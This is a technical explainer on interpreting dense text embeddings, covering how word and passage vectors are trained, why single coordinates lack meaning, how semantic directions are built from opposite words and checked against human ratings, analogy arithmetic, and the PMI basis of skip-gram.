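# Interpreting dense text embeddings: reading semantic directions and tracing them back to words and passages

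## How text becomes vectors, and what it means to interpret a direction

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or a few thousand long, that a language model assigns to a word or a text. The list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. Texts with related meanings tend to get nearby points, and search engines, text classifiers and chatbots that look up documents all rely on this. Engineers call these embeddings dense because nearly every entry is nonzero, whereas a table of word counts is mostly zeros. The entries have no labels. Interpreting an embedding means finding out what its position stands for, in terms a person can state and check, and often also finding the text responsible for that position.

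### Words and their neighbours

Embeddings are based on an idea from linguistics called the distributional hypothesis, which says that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Someone who doesn't know the word "rooibos" but keeps seeing it near "cup", "brew" and "kettle" can guess roughly what it is. Textbooks credit the hypothesis to two linguists of the 1950s, Zellig Harris and J.R. Firth. Sahlgren (2008) reads Harris as proposing a method that uses distributional facts to establish the basic classes of a language, whose members behave alike. Firth supplied the slogan, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?*, find two divergent theories of meaning in the work of Harris and Firth, one confined to linguistic forms and one that includes a broader context in a word's company. Vectors learned from text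 alone can only reflect the narrower theory.

The simplest way to turn the hypothesis into numbers is to count how often words appear near each other. A program slides a window of a few words along a large collection of text (a corpus) and records which words occur together. Each word then has a row of co-occurrence counts, which is already a very long vector. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) illustrates what these counts capture with the words "ice" and "steam" in a corpus of six billion tokens. "Solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is about a twelfth as probable. The ratio is 1.36 for "water", which is related to both, and 0.96 for "fashion", which is related to neither. A ratio far from 1 therefore marks a word that helps distinguish ice from steam. Raw counts are bad at singling out such words because very common words like "the" and "and"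 dominate them, so researchers often divide each count by the count expected by chance. The logarithm of that ratio is called pointwise mutual information.

A static word vector squeezes the same information into one short, fixed list per word. The tool that made such vectors popular was word2vec, from Google: Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, learned good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Its skip-gram variant never writes out a table of counts. It gives every word two vectors, one for when the word stands in the middle of the window and one for when it is a neighbour, and adjusts both so that the middle word predicts its neighbours. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, made this cheap with a trick called negative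 sampling. For each true pair of a middle word *w* and a neighbour *c*, the program draws a few random words *n*₁ … *n*ₖ and adjusts the vectors to raise

log σ(*c*·*w*) + log σ(−*n*₁·*w*) + … + log σ(−*n*ₖ·*w*).

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term pulls the word's vector towards that of its real neighbour, and the other terms push it away from those of the random words. With a large corpus, two to five random words are enough. The program was not explicitly taught geography, but the vector for "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" was closer to "Paris" than to any other word.

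GloVe, from Stanford, fits its vectors directly to the logarithms of word co-occurrence counts, without using a sliding window during training. It got 75% of a well-known set of analogies right, but its accuracy fell below 30% on a larger set, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The Madrid example is therefore a poor guide to how regular these spaces are in general.

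### From words to passages

A static vector is the same in every sentence, so "club" has one vector whether it means a golf club, a sandwich or a nightclub. Contextual models adjust a word's vector to the text around it. BERT, a contextual model that Google released in 2018, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each one a starting vector, and passes these vectors through 12 or 24 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's vector with information from the other tokens. The final vector for "club" is therefore different in "club sandwich" and "golf club".

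Search needs one vector per passage, but BERT produces one per token. The standard remedy is mean pooling, which averages the token vectors *x*₁ … *x*ₙ to give the text embedding (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)/*n*. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) found that this worked poorly on BERT without further training. The paper tested how closely the similarity of two sentence vectors followed human ratings, on a scale where 100 means the same ranking. Averaged BERT vectors scored 54.81 across seven datasets, behind averaged GloVe vectors at 61.32. The vector of a special marker at the front of the text, which many people were using as a summary, scored 29.19. Reimers and Gurevych then trained BERT further on about a million sentence pairs, labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. This raised the score for averaged BERT vectors to 74.89.

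Current embedders mostly use a more direct kind of pair training. The contrastive loss in *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) pulls a query and a related passage closer together and pushes away passages that resemble the query but are unrelated. Training can also start from a text generator. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian language models, averages the last layer's token vectors, scales the result to length 1 and retrains the whole network on roughly 1.2 million pairs. According to the paper, a model can exploit shared vocabulary and names in such pairs as well as deeper similarity of meaning.

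Averaging loses information, since two texts can have the same mean even when their token vectors are distributed quite differently. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, scored this loss from 0 to 1 on 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. Plain BERT averaged 0.396, while GTE-base, a contrastive embedder built on BERT, averaged only 0.018. However, one embedder built on the smaller MiniLM scored 0.313, worse than MiniLM's own 0.242. Where the loss is small, it seems to be because a text's token vectors move closer together as they pass through the layers. That suits search but makes it harder to tell which word contributed what, because the vector at each word's position by then probably reflects much of the rest of the text.

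### Dot products, projections and regions

Take three invented vectors with two entries each: ice = (4, 3), snow = (3, 4) and steam = (4, −3). The dot product of ice and snow is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, and that of ice and steam is 4×4 + 3×(−3) = 7. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. All three vectors have length 5, so the cosines are 24/25 = 0.96 and 7/25 = 0.28. Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones, and does not depend on their lengths.

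A direction is itself a vector, usually of length 1, along which some property is supposed to increase. Subtracting steam from ice gives (0, 6), or (0, 1) after scaling. The projection of an embedding onto this direction is its dot product with it: 3 for ice, 4 for snow, −3 for steam. Snow wasn't used to build the direction, but its projection is positive like that of ice, which weakly suggests that the direction has to do with being solid, frozen, or cold. Doubling snow to (6, 8) would double its projection but leave its cosines unchanged, so it matters whether a study reports projections or cosines.

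A region is a part of the space, such as all vectors whose cosine similarity with the vector for "ice" exceeds 0.9. This region contains "snow" but not "steam". Directions suit properties that come in degrees, such as formality, while topics are often better described as regions.

### Why single coordinates need not mean anything

In the toy space the second coordinate happens to separate the solids from the gas. It is tempting to look for the same thing in a real embedding and ask what entry 217 of 768 stands for. Usually there is no good answer, and a rotation shows why. Turn the whole toy space about its origin by sending each (*x*, *y*) to (0.6*x* − 0.8*y*, 0.8*x* + 0.6*y*):

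| Vector | Before | After | Projection on the ice–steam direction, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice | (4, 3) | (0, 5) | 3 |
| snow | (3, 4) | (−1.4, 4.8) | 4 |
| steam | (4, −3) | (4.8, 1.4) | −3 |

The second coordinate is now positive for all three words. The dot product of ice and snow is still 24, and that of ice and steam is still 7. The direction has rotated too, to (−0.8, 0.6), and the projections onto it are unchanged. Rotation preserves dot products in any number of dimensions. A rotation is a matrix *Q* with *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, so (*Qa*)·(*Qb*) = *a*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Qb* = *a*·*b*. Since the skip-gram objective depends on the vectors only through their dot products, a rotated copy of the model fits the corpus exactly as well as the original.

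Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, shows that skip-gram leaves even more freedom in the choice of coordinates. The model depends on products between word vectors and neighbour vectors, which stay the same if one applies any invertible matrix to the word vectors and makes the compensating change to the neighbour vectors. Rotations and reflections preserve the cosines between words, but other invertible matrices can change them by stretching the space. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar freedom at the last layer of large language models, where a suitable change of coordinates for the context vectors and the vectors of candidate next words leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

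The orientation of a word space is random on every training run, according to *Word Embeddings* (2020), so studies of stability compare quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as cosine similarity. Zobnin trained two models on the Russian Wikipedia and listed the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each coordinate. The two models' lists had little in common at first, but after Zobnin rotated each model to a standard set of axes, the leading axes matched well.

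A direction can have meaning even if no single coordinate does. Words of positive sentiment may well lie close together, though *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) calls it unlikely that any one original coordinate describes positive sentiment. In *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, Dufter and Schütze (2019) rotate word spaces so that a chosen meaning lies along one axis, without losing information. Training can also tie meaning to the axes by penalising nonzero entries. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that only reordering the axes or flipping their signs leaves such a penalty unchanged. Without a method that ties meaning to the axes, a claim about a particular coordinate, such as coordinate 217, applies only to one training run.

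### Four claims about a direction

Someone who announces that a model "has a direction for formality" may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

They may mean that a simple formula predicts formality from the vectors. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on embeddings. Lee and colleagues require that, for a given model, layer, property and set of texts, some matrix *W* and offset *b* exist such that *W*·emb(*x*) + *b* matches the property's true value on text *x* with an average error below some tolerance. A claim that leaves any of these unspecified cannot be refuted. The choice of property alone can determine whether a probe succeeds. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on move records from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it was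 "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

Someone who says that a direction represents formality may mean that "formality" is the right name for it. A successful probe doesn't establish this, since formal texts also tend to have longer words and fewer jokes, and the probe could be detecting either. The name is a guess about what the texts at the high end have in common, and it needs testing. In the intrusion test, an old check on word lists, an annotator sees six words, five of which belong together, and has to spot the sixth. Studies may also use the same name for different things. Lee and colleagues observe that some studies of "gender" turn "king" into "queen", while others look at bias in sentences about nurses, and a result for one does not carry over to the other.

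They may mean that the model uses the direction when it produces its output. A vector can contain information that doesn't affect what the network does next, and no probe can rule that out. An intervention can test for use by changing the vector along the direction and checking whether the output changes to match. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began writing about the bridge. For a search embedder that ranks documents by dot product, adding α times a direction *u* to a document's vector changes its score against a query *q* by α(*q*·*u*), so the change affects scores only for queries that have a nonzero component along *u*.

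Yao and colleagues point out that a probe's weights and a shift added to an embedding are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. This is one reason why a direction that predicts a property well may be a poor one to push an embedding along. If we stretch the first axis of the space to twice its size, the first entry of the shift doubles, while the first entry of the probe has to halve to give the same readings. Under a rotation both transform in the same way, which makes the difference easy to overlook.

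Finally, they may mean that identifiable text accounts for the direction. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that a simple linear map leads from a subject to its related object when the two often occur together in the training data, as countries and capitals do. The map tends to fail for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. The linear form may therefore come from co-occurrence counts, but the evidence is correlational, and causation is still an open question.

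### The words of the input and the passages of the training corpus

Tracing a direction to text can mean finding the words in a sentence that affect its projection, or finding the training passages that gave those words their associations. Suppose an embedder places "The nurse finished the night shift" towards the female end of a gender direction, and removing "nurse" lowers the projection. This shows that the word affects the projection, but not why. Training passages where "nurse" appeared near "she" and "her" can explain the word's association with women, though they don't show that this particular projection depended on it.

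A static word vector's input is just the word, so only the corpus needs investigating. For a text embedding, both the input text and the training data are hard to search. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that an alignment between the token vectors of two texts is not an alignment between their words, because the layers have already mixed context into each vector. The training data includes at least two bodies of text, the general corpus and the later pairs. Where pair training updates the whole network, as in *Neurograf v1*, a direction may come partly from each.

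The evidence people need depends on how they use the model. The operator of a search system wants to know why one document came up and another did not. Opitz and colleagues note that a high score may reflect shared meaning, looser relatedness or mere overlap of words, and that in sensitive fields the operator may have to justify the results, possibly in a legal setting. An explanation starts with the words of the query and the document. Social scientists more often need evidence from the corpus. Gen AI for Sociology's *Week 2*, a course page, lists stereotypes, ideological placement and cultural meaning among the applications of word vectors. Results on these topics are interesting mainly as findings about the people who wrote the text, and they remain weak until someone can produce the passages that support them.

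Auditors of AI models have a harder job, because after finding a direction they must also establish that the model's behaviour depends on it. Researchers have reported directions for deception, sycophancy and gender bias, all of which appear in Lee and colleagues' inventory. A developer who wants to prevent such behaviour in the next model will also want to know which training text to change.

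## Building a direction from opposite words and checking it against human ratings

The most common way to get a direction is to subtract the vector for a word from the vector for its opposite. Subtracting "small" from "large", for example, should give a direction that points from small things towards large ones, so that "whale" has a higher projection onto it than "mouse". Psychologists have used similar scales since the 1950s, when they began asking people to rate words from warm to cold or soft to hard. People can rate whales and mice for size too, so the projections are easy to check against human ratings.

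### From word pairs to a scale

One pair gives only a rough direction, so researchers usually combine several. They choose pairs of opposites, subtract the vectors within each pair, divide each difference by its own length so that every pair has equal weight, and average the results. With *N* pairs, where *p*ⱼ and *n*ⱼ are the vectors at the two ends of pair *j* and ‖ ‖ means length, the direction is

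*d* = (1/*N*) Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ − *n*ⱼ)/‖*p*ⱼ − *n*ⱼ‖.

Projecting any other word onto *d* gives its position on the scale.

Suppose that large = (9, 5), small = (1, −1), huge = (3, 6) and tiny = (3, 1). The difference large − small is (8, 6), with length 10, and huge − tiny is (0, 5), with length 5. Dividing each difference by its length gives (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and their average is (0.4, 0.8). The table gives the positions of three animals on this scale after stretching the direction to length 1. It also shows the result of averaging the raw differences instead, which gives (4, 5.5).

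| Animal | Vector | Projection, equal weights | Projection, raw differences | Cosine, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whale | (1, 6) | 5.81 | 5.44 | 0.96 |
| elephant | (6, 3) | 5.37 | 5.96 | 0.80 |
| mouse | (2, 1) | 1.79 | 1.99 | 0.80 |

The whale ranks as larger than the elephant if both pairs have equal weight. Averaging the raw differences reverses that order, because the large–small difference is twice as long as the other and so gets twice the weight. Cosines give the elephant and the mouse the same score, since their vectors point the same way and differ only in length. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) averages raw differences and uses projections, while *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) gives the pairs equal weight and uses cosines.

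Subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" cancels what the two have in common, which is most of what the vector for "large" contains. Opposites tend to have similar vectors because people write about, say, large dogs and small dogs in much the same way. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) built the BERT-based scales in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* partly to get around this similarity.

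Each property needs its own pairs, because there seems to be no general direction of oppositeness. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, found that cosine similarities between opposites were much like those between synonyms. When the training and test pairs had no words in common, a linear classifier distinguished opposites from synonyms with 47–52% accuracy, which is about chance, while a small neural network reached 64–85%. Word order may partly explain the linear classifier's failure, since swapping the words in a pair reverses the difference between their embeddings.

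### Do people agree with the scale?

Grand and colleagues tested the method on 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size, cities by cost and first names by gender. Each end of a property had three words, for example "large, big, huge" and "small, little, tiny", and the direction was the average of the nine possible differences between word vectors from opposite ends. They used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, 25 people rated every item on a slider from 0 to 100. Grand and colleagues had started with 56 combinations but dropped four because the raters hardly agreed.

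The median correlation between the projections and the average ratings was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none. It exceeded 0.5 in 25 of the 52 tests. When two items were compared on a property such as size, danger or price, the typical direction agreed with people about which ranked higher 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Disagreement among the raters explains little of the shortfall, since the ratings of one half of the group typically correlated at 0.94 with those of the other half. After adjusting for this disagreement, Grand and colleagues estimated that a typical direction captures 27% of the explainable variation.

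Results varied widely around the median. The correlation was 0.94 for names by gender, but −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by indoor or outdoor work, so the last two directions were useless. Grand and colleagues suggest that a property may be harder to recover if speakers describe it inconsistently, but they do not test this. Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared publicly available embeddings with surveys on 17 dimensions of social meaning and found a close match on average, but a much better one for gender than for race. A good result for a gender direction is therefore weak evidence that any other direction works, even in the same embedding.

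A few easy items could have produced the high correlations. "Whale", for example, probably appears near "huge" often enough to land at the large end of any size scale. When Grand and colleagues removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings from the 32 tests with statistically significant results, the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. People also agree less about items with middling ratings, and the correlation did not fall significantly more steeply than agreement among the raters. The directions seem to order these middling items too, though less accurately.

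The same study confirms that subtraction matters. Projecting onto the words at only one end, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", gave a median correlation of 0.06. The choice of embedding mattered less but still made a difference, with medians of 0.42 for BERT, 0.41 for FastText (a static model that also uses pieces of words), 0.33 for word2vec and 0.26 for ELMo, an early contextual model.

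### Choosing the words

Grand and colleagues picked their opposites by intuition, as most researchers do. Even well-chosen pairs agree only loosely. Each of the nine lines for a property had an average cosine of 0.533 with the mean of the other eight, even though many of the lines shared a word, compared with 0.095 for lines from different properties. So the pairs for a property have something in common, but each also reflects a good deal that is unrelated to the property.

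Some of the unintended meaning in a direction can be systematic. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) drew a line from "football" to "softball" in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The occupations closest to the softball end included "pitcher", a softball position, but also "receptionist", which has no obvious connection to the sport. They estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the link between "receptionist" and softball, and −1% of the link for "pitcher". Someone who labeled the line with the names of the two sports would have been measuring gender without knowing it.

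*Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) describes two ways to check a word list. Antoniak and Mimno (2021) project the whole vocabulary onto the direction and see whether the two sets of starting words end up far apart. Lucy and colleagues leave out one starting word at a time, rebuild the direction from the rest, and check whether the missing word falls nearer its own end. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026) gives sociologists a reliability coefficient, which scores a word list on simulated documents whose word probabilities shift step by step. All of these checks measure consistency, so if every pair for wealth also runs from a casual word to a formal one, the list will pass even though the direction is partly about formality.

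Comparing a direction with human ratings can catch this kind of mistake, at least for words people have rated. Boutyline and Johnston's *Forging better axes* (2025) is about making these directions more reliable. It draws on a survey in which, according to Kozlowski and colleagues, 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population, rated 360 words on 40 scales, with an average of 24 ratings for each word on each scale. Kozlowski and colleagues later used these ratings to test directions in large language models, but they had to drop some scales, such as deserving–undeserving, because there weren't enough pairs of opposites. Some properties that people can readily rate may not have enough opposite words for this method.

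### Other ways to compute the direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs such as she–he and mother–father and, instead of averaging the differences *d*₁, …, *d*₁₀, computed their first principal component. This is the vector *u* of length 1 for which the sum of squared projections, (*u*·*d*₁)² + … + (*u*·*d*₁₀)², is largest. In the toy example it coincides with the average direction. The two methods give different results if someone enters a pair backwards. With tiny − huge in place of huge − tiny, the average becomes (0.4, −0.2), which is useless as a size scale, while the principal component stays the same because squaring removes the sign. For the same reason, the researcher has to decide afterwards which end is which.

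We can also calculate the share of the differences' total squared length that lies along the principal component, which is 80% in the toy example. A low share would mean that the pairs have no single direction in common, which an average would not reveal.

DensRay, the method behind Dufter and Schütze's rotated word spaces, does without pairs. It starts from words that carry one of two labels, such as positive and negative, and takes the difference *d* between every two labelled words. It then finds the vector *q* of length 1 that maximises

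α₁ Σ (*q*·*d*)² over words with different labels − α₂ Σ (*q*·*d*)² over words with the same label,

where α₁ and α₂ are weights. A good axis under this rule pulls the two classes apart and also keeps the words within each class together. The whole expression can be written as *q*ᵀ*Aq* for a symmetric matrix *A* computed from the differences. Its maximum lies at the eigenvector of *A* with the largest eigenvalue (an eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it). A computer can find this exactly, whereas DensRay's predecessor, Densifier, searched for an answer step by step and occasionally ended up with a bad one.

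Dufter and Schütze tested DensRay and Densifier on lists of words labelled for sentiment or concreteness in five languages. The average rank correlation with the labels of unseen words was 0.581 for DensRay, 0.580 for Densifier and 0.618 for a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier. Dufter and Schütze also removed DensRay's gender axis from a word space, which eliminated much of the gender information but not all of it. Before the removal, the occupation with the largest gap in favour of "woman" was "actress", whose cosine similarity with "woman" was 0.23 higher than with "man". Afterwards it was "lawyer", with a gap of 0.11.

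When human ratings are available, a direction can be fitted to them directly. Erk and Apidianaki tried this with Grand and colleagues' data. They looked for a vector *f* that minimises Σ(*w*·*f* − *cy* − *b*)², where *w* is a word's vector, *y* is its average rating, and *c* and *b* are constants that convert one scale into the other. The fit was perfect for every property, but it was also perfect after they shuffled the ratings among the words, so it was not evidence that the direction captured the property. With 300 entries per vector and at most about 50 rated words, some direction will match any set of ratings. Probes carry the same risk. On unseen words, the fitted directions put 54% of pairs in the right order, compared with 64% for directions built by simply averaging over opposites.

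They then combined the two sources with a new rule that also penalises a direction for differing from the averaged one, and treats the starting words as if people had given them extreme ratings. With GloVe vectors, this raised the score to 80%. The gain was 27.3 points on the 20% of tests where the averaged direction had done worst, and 1.7 points on the 20% where it had done best. On formality and complexity, where the averages already worked, the combined method was slightly worse with GloVe.

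Part of the improvement probably comes from the scoring. Erk and Apidianaki compare each unseen word with both the training words and other unseen words, and a direction fitted to the training words is likely to put those in the right places. If so, giving every unseen word the average rating would still get about three quarters of the comparisons with training words right. The size of the errors is more informative. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so always guessing the average has a mean squared error of about 1. The combined method's typical error was 0.7 with GloVe, modestly better than guessing the average. With BERT and its relative RoBERTa it was 2.0 and 1.9, worse than guessing the average.

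The averaged direction for size ranked "ant" just below "mammoth" and "whale" among 13 animals. Adding the human ratings moved "ant" down to sixth from the bottom, still above "hamster". The averaged direction also greatly overestimated the size of "mammoth". Erk and Apidianaki suggest this may be because the word is also an adjective meaning enormous.

### Scales inside large language models

A large language model looks up each token's starting vector in a table called the embedding matrix. These vectors don't depend on context, so the method for static word vectors works on them unchanged. Kozlowski and colleagues applied it to Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They used ten pairs of opposites for each of 28 scales from Boutyline and Johnston's survey, and compared the results with human ratings of the 301 survey words, out of 360, that correspond to single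 tokens.

Correlations with the ratings ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models gave similar but somewhat weaker results. These correlations seem to vary less than Grand and colleagues', but the tasks differ. Grand and colleagues ordered items within one category, such as sports or items of clothing. The survey's words include "fraud", "peace", "tornado" and "puppies", which differ so much in pleasantness that even a rough measure of good and bad would match the ratings fairly well.

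Psychologists have long known that people's ratings on dozens of scales reduce to about three dimensions: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. Kozlowski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the models by running a principal component analysis on the table of 301 words and 28 projections. Three components explained between 40 and 55% of the variance, compared with the roughly 11% expected if the scales were unrelated. The first component was good–bad in the survey and in all three Gemma models. The second matched less closely. Its extreme words suggested weakness and power in the survey, whereas in the models they ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery". The third was roughly calm–active in both.

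Kozlowski and colleagues also tested making the scales less alike by whitening the token vectors, which spread out further in some directions than in others. Whitening evens out the spread by multiplying every vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the vectors' covariance matrix, a table of how their entries vary together. Park and colleagues had proposed it in 2023 to separate concepts, so that one could be changed without changing the others. After whitening, the correlations with human ratings were about 20% lower on average, a drop that would lower a correlation of 0.5 to 0.4.

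### Moving a word along a scale

A direction can agree with human ratings without the model using it. To test whether models use these directions, Kozlowski and colleagues asked them questions such as "Do you associate winter more with kind or cruel?" and recorded the probabilities of the two answers, averaging over the ten word pairs for each scale and both orders of the words. They then changed the vector for "winter" in the embedding matrix by adding a step along one of the 28 directions, equal to 35% of the vector's length, and rescaling the result to the original length. After this change, they repeated the questions for the other scales.

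Pushing "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call it kind. Across all pairs of scales, such side effects grew in line with the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest model, the most closely aligned pairs had side effects of about 10 percentage points. The side effects were smaller in the two larger models but still clearly visible.

Geometry partly explains this, because a step along one direction also moves a word along any other direction that isn't perpendicular to it. With a cosine of 0.3, a step of 35% along one scale is also a step of 10.5% along the other. But geometry alone can't predict what the model will answer after dozens more layers. The experiment shows that the answers follow a word's position in the embedding matrix, at least for questions about associations. It is not yet known whether the same shift would affect how a model writes about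 winter when it isn't asked to choose between two adjectives.

### Interference or a fact about meaning

Many interpretability researchers would suspect that the directions overlap because of interference. A network that must represent more properties than it has dimensions can give them nearly perpendicular directions, an arrangement known as superposition. On this view, the small overlaps are a meaningless side effect of fitting everything in, and it is best to remove them.

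Kozlowski and colleagues argue instead that the overlaps reflect how people think. People tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big, so a space that places "soft" and "kind" on related scales is accurate. The best evidence is that the cosines between pairs of directions have a correlation of 0.76 with the survey correlations between the same pairs of scales, far more than random overlaps would produce. Many of the cosines were also between 0.1 and 0.3, even though a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. The pattern isn't specific to large language models. Hollis and Westbury (2016), in *The principals of meaning*, had already found that word2vec's skip-gram space is organised mainly by emotional distinctions, as human ratings are.

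The case is good but incomplete. A correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation in the cosines unexplained, and interference may account for some of it. The choice of words may also contribute, because if the pairs for two scales both run from pleasant to unpleasant words, their directions will overlap for that reason alone. The whitening result is hard to interpret too. Whitening magnifies the directions in which the vectors vary least, and if those contain mostly noise, the match with human ratings would get worse under either reading. The intervention doesn't distinguish the two readings, since both predict side effects proportional to the cosine.

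Whether to remove the overlap depends on the purpose. A sociologist studying what people associate with kindness should leave it in, but a developer who wants to change only one property of a model has reason to remove it, or at least to check the neighbouring scales for side effects. The overlap also weakens the validation studies, because a kind–cruel direction could reach a correlation of 0.5 with ratings of kindness just by separating good things from bad ones. The evidence would be more convincing if the kind–cruel direction predicted those ratings better than the good–bad direction does.

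### King, man, woman, queen

Analogies like the one that led from "Madrid" to "Paris" use the same kind of subtraction, but with a single pair of words. In the most famous one, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" supposedly gives "queen". This is a much harder test of a direction than ordering animals by size, because the result has to identify one word in the entire vocabulary.

In practice it usually doesn't, unless the program ignores the three words in the question when it looks for the nearest vector, as the standard procedure does. *Sentence Analogies* (2020), which credits Linzen, Schluter, and Nissim and colleagues with drawing attention to this rule, notes that it drastically improves the scores and may bias the results. Linzen (2016) measured the rule's effect in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*. Without the rule, according to *Deconstructing Word Embeddings*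 (2019), accuracy fell to zero in nine of the 15 categories of Google's standard analogy set. Most of the time the answer was the word the arithmetic had started from, here "king".

A little algebra shows why. Let all the vectors have length 1. The score of a candidate *x* is then proportional to *x*·king + *x*·(woman − man). Comparing the scores of "queen" and "king", we find that "queen" wins only if

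(queen − king)·(woman − man) > 1 − queen·king.

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of queen − king. If the two differences are equally long, "queen" scores higher than "king" only if the cosine between the differences is above ½. Suppose king and queen have a cosine of 0.7, as do man and woman, but the cosine between the two differences is only 0.3. The left-hand side is then 0.18 and the right-hand side 0.3, so the answer is "king". If the program excludes "king", the answer may well be "queen", mostly because it was already close to "king". *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concludes that in real embeddings, too, the differences are not similar enough for the arithmetic to work.

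In some categories the subtraction hardly matters. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* reports that, for plural nouns, Linzen got 70% of the answers right by taking the nearest neighbour of the starting word, and the full method improved on this by only 10%. The vectors for "cat" and "cats" are so close that adding the difference barely moves the starting point. Linzen therefore proposed comparing the method with baselines that leave out the subtraction, and also running the analogies in reverse, which should make no difference if the score really measures consistent differences. According to *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), Linzen and Rogers et al. (2017) both found that accuracy depends heavily on how near the words in the question are to one another, and drops as the related words become less similar.

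The rule against repeating a word from the question also affects claims about bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the Google News vectors complete "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse". A program that follows the rule cannot answer "doctor", however close "doctor" is to the computed point, so an answer like this is poor evidence of a stereotype unless we know what the unrestricted answer would have been. Their list of occupations avoids this problem because projecting words onto the she–he line excludes none of them. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were the most extreme at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the "he" end.

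A direction can thus fail the analogy test and still be good enough to order words, because errors in the direction lower its correlation with ratings gradually, while an analogy is either right or wrong. Averaging also helps. Grand and colleagues' lines had a cosine of 0.533 with the mean of the eight others for the same property. The lines from two separate word pairs will usually have a lower cosine than that, so many fall below the ½ that an unaided analogy needs.

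Some kinds of analogy often fail even when many examples of the relation are used at once. Dufter and Schütze learned an axis from all the other pairs in a category and combined it with cosine similarity to the query word. On a broad set of analogies with the Google News vectors, this method found the right word 88% of the time for inflections, such as singular and plural, but 35% of the time for facts about the world and 19% for dictionary relations such as synonymy.

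## Why co-occurrence counts produce straight directions

Subtracting one word2vec vector from another often gives a direction that also relates other pairs of words, even though the training objective doesn't include concepts such as gender or size. Co-occurrence counts seem to explain this. If the words around "king" differ from those around "queen" in the same way that the words around "man" differ from those around "woman", then vectors that reproduce the counts must have parallel differences. For static word vectors, researchers can trace almost every step from the text to the geometry of the vectors.

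### The table behind the vectors

Written out, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words is

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))].

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of the word *x*, *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of finding *x* and *y* in the same window, and the logarithm is natural. PMI is zero when two words occur independently and negative when they appear together less often than they would if they were independent. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) gives "costa" and "rica" as a pair with a very high PMI, and "politics" and "cereal" as a pair with a PMI that is probably negative.

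Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), showed that word2vec's skip-gram variant with negative sampling is approximating a table of PMI values. Suppose a word *w* and a neighbour *c* occur together *a* times in the corpus and would do so *b* times by chance. With *k* random words for each true pair, the program also meets this pair about *kb* times as a false example. If *t* is the dot product *w*·*c*, the part of the objective that depends on it is

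*a* log σ(*t*) + *kb* log σ(−*t*).

This is largest when *a* σ(−*t*) = *kb* σ(*t*). Since σ(*t*)/σ(−*t*) = exp(*t*), the maximum is at *t* = log(*a*/*kb*), which is PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*. Training therefore pushes every dot product towards the pair's PMI minus a constant.

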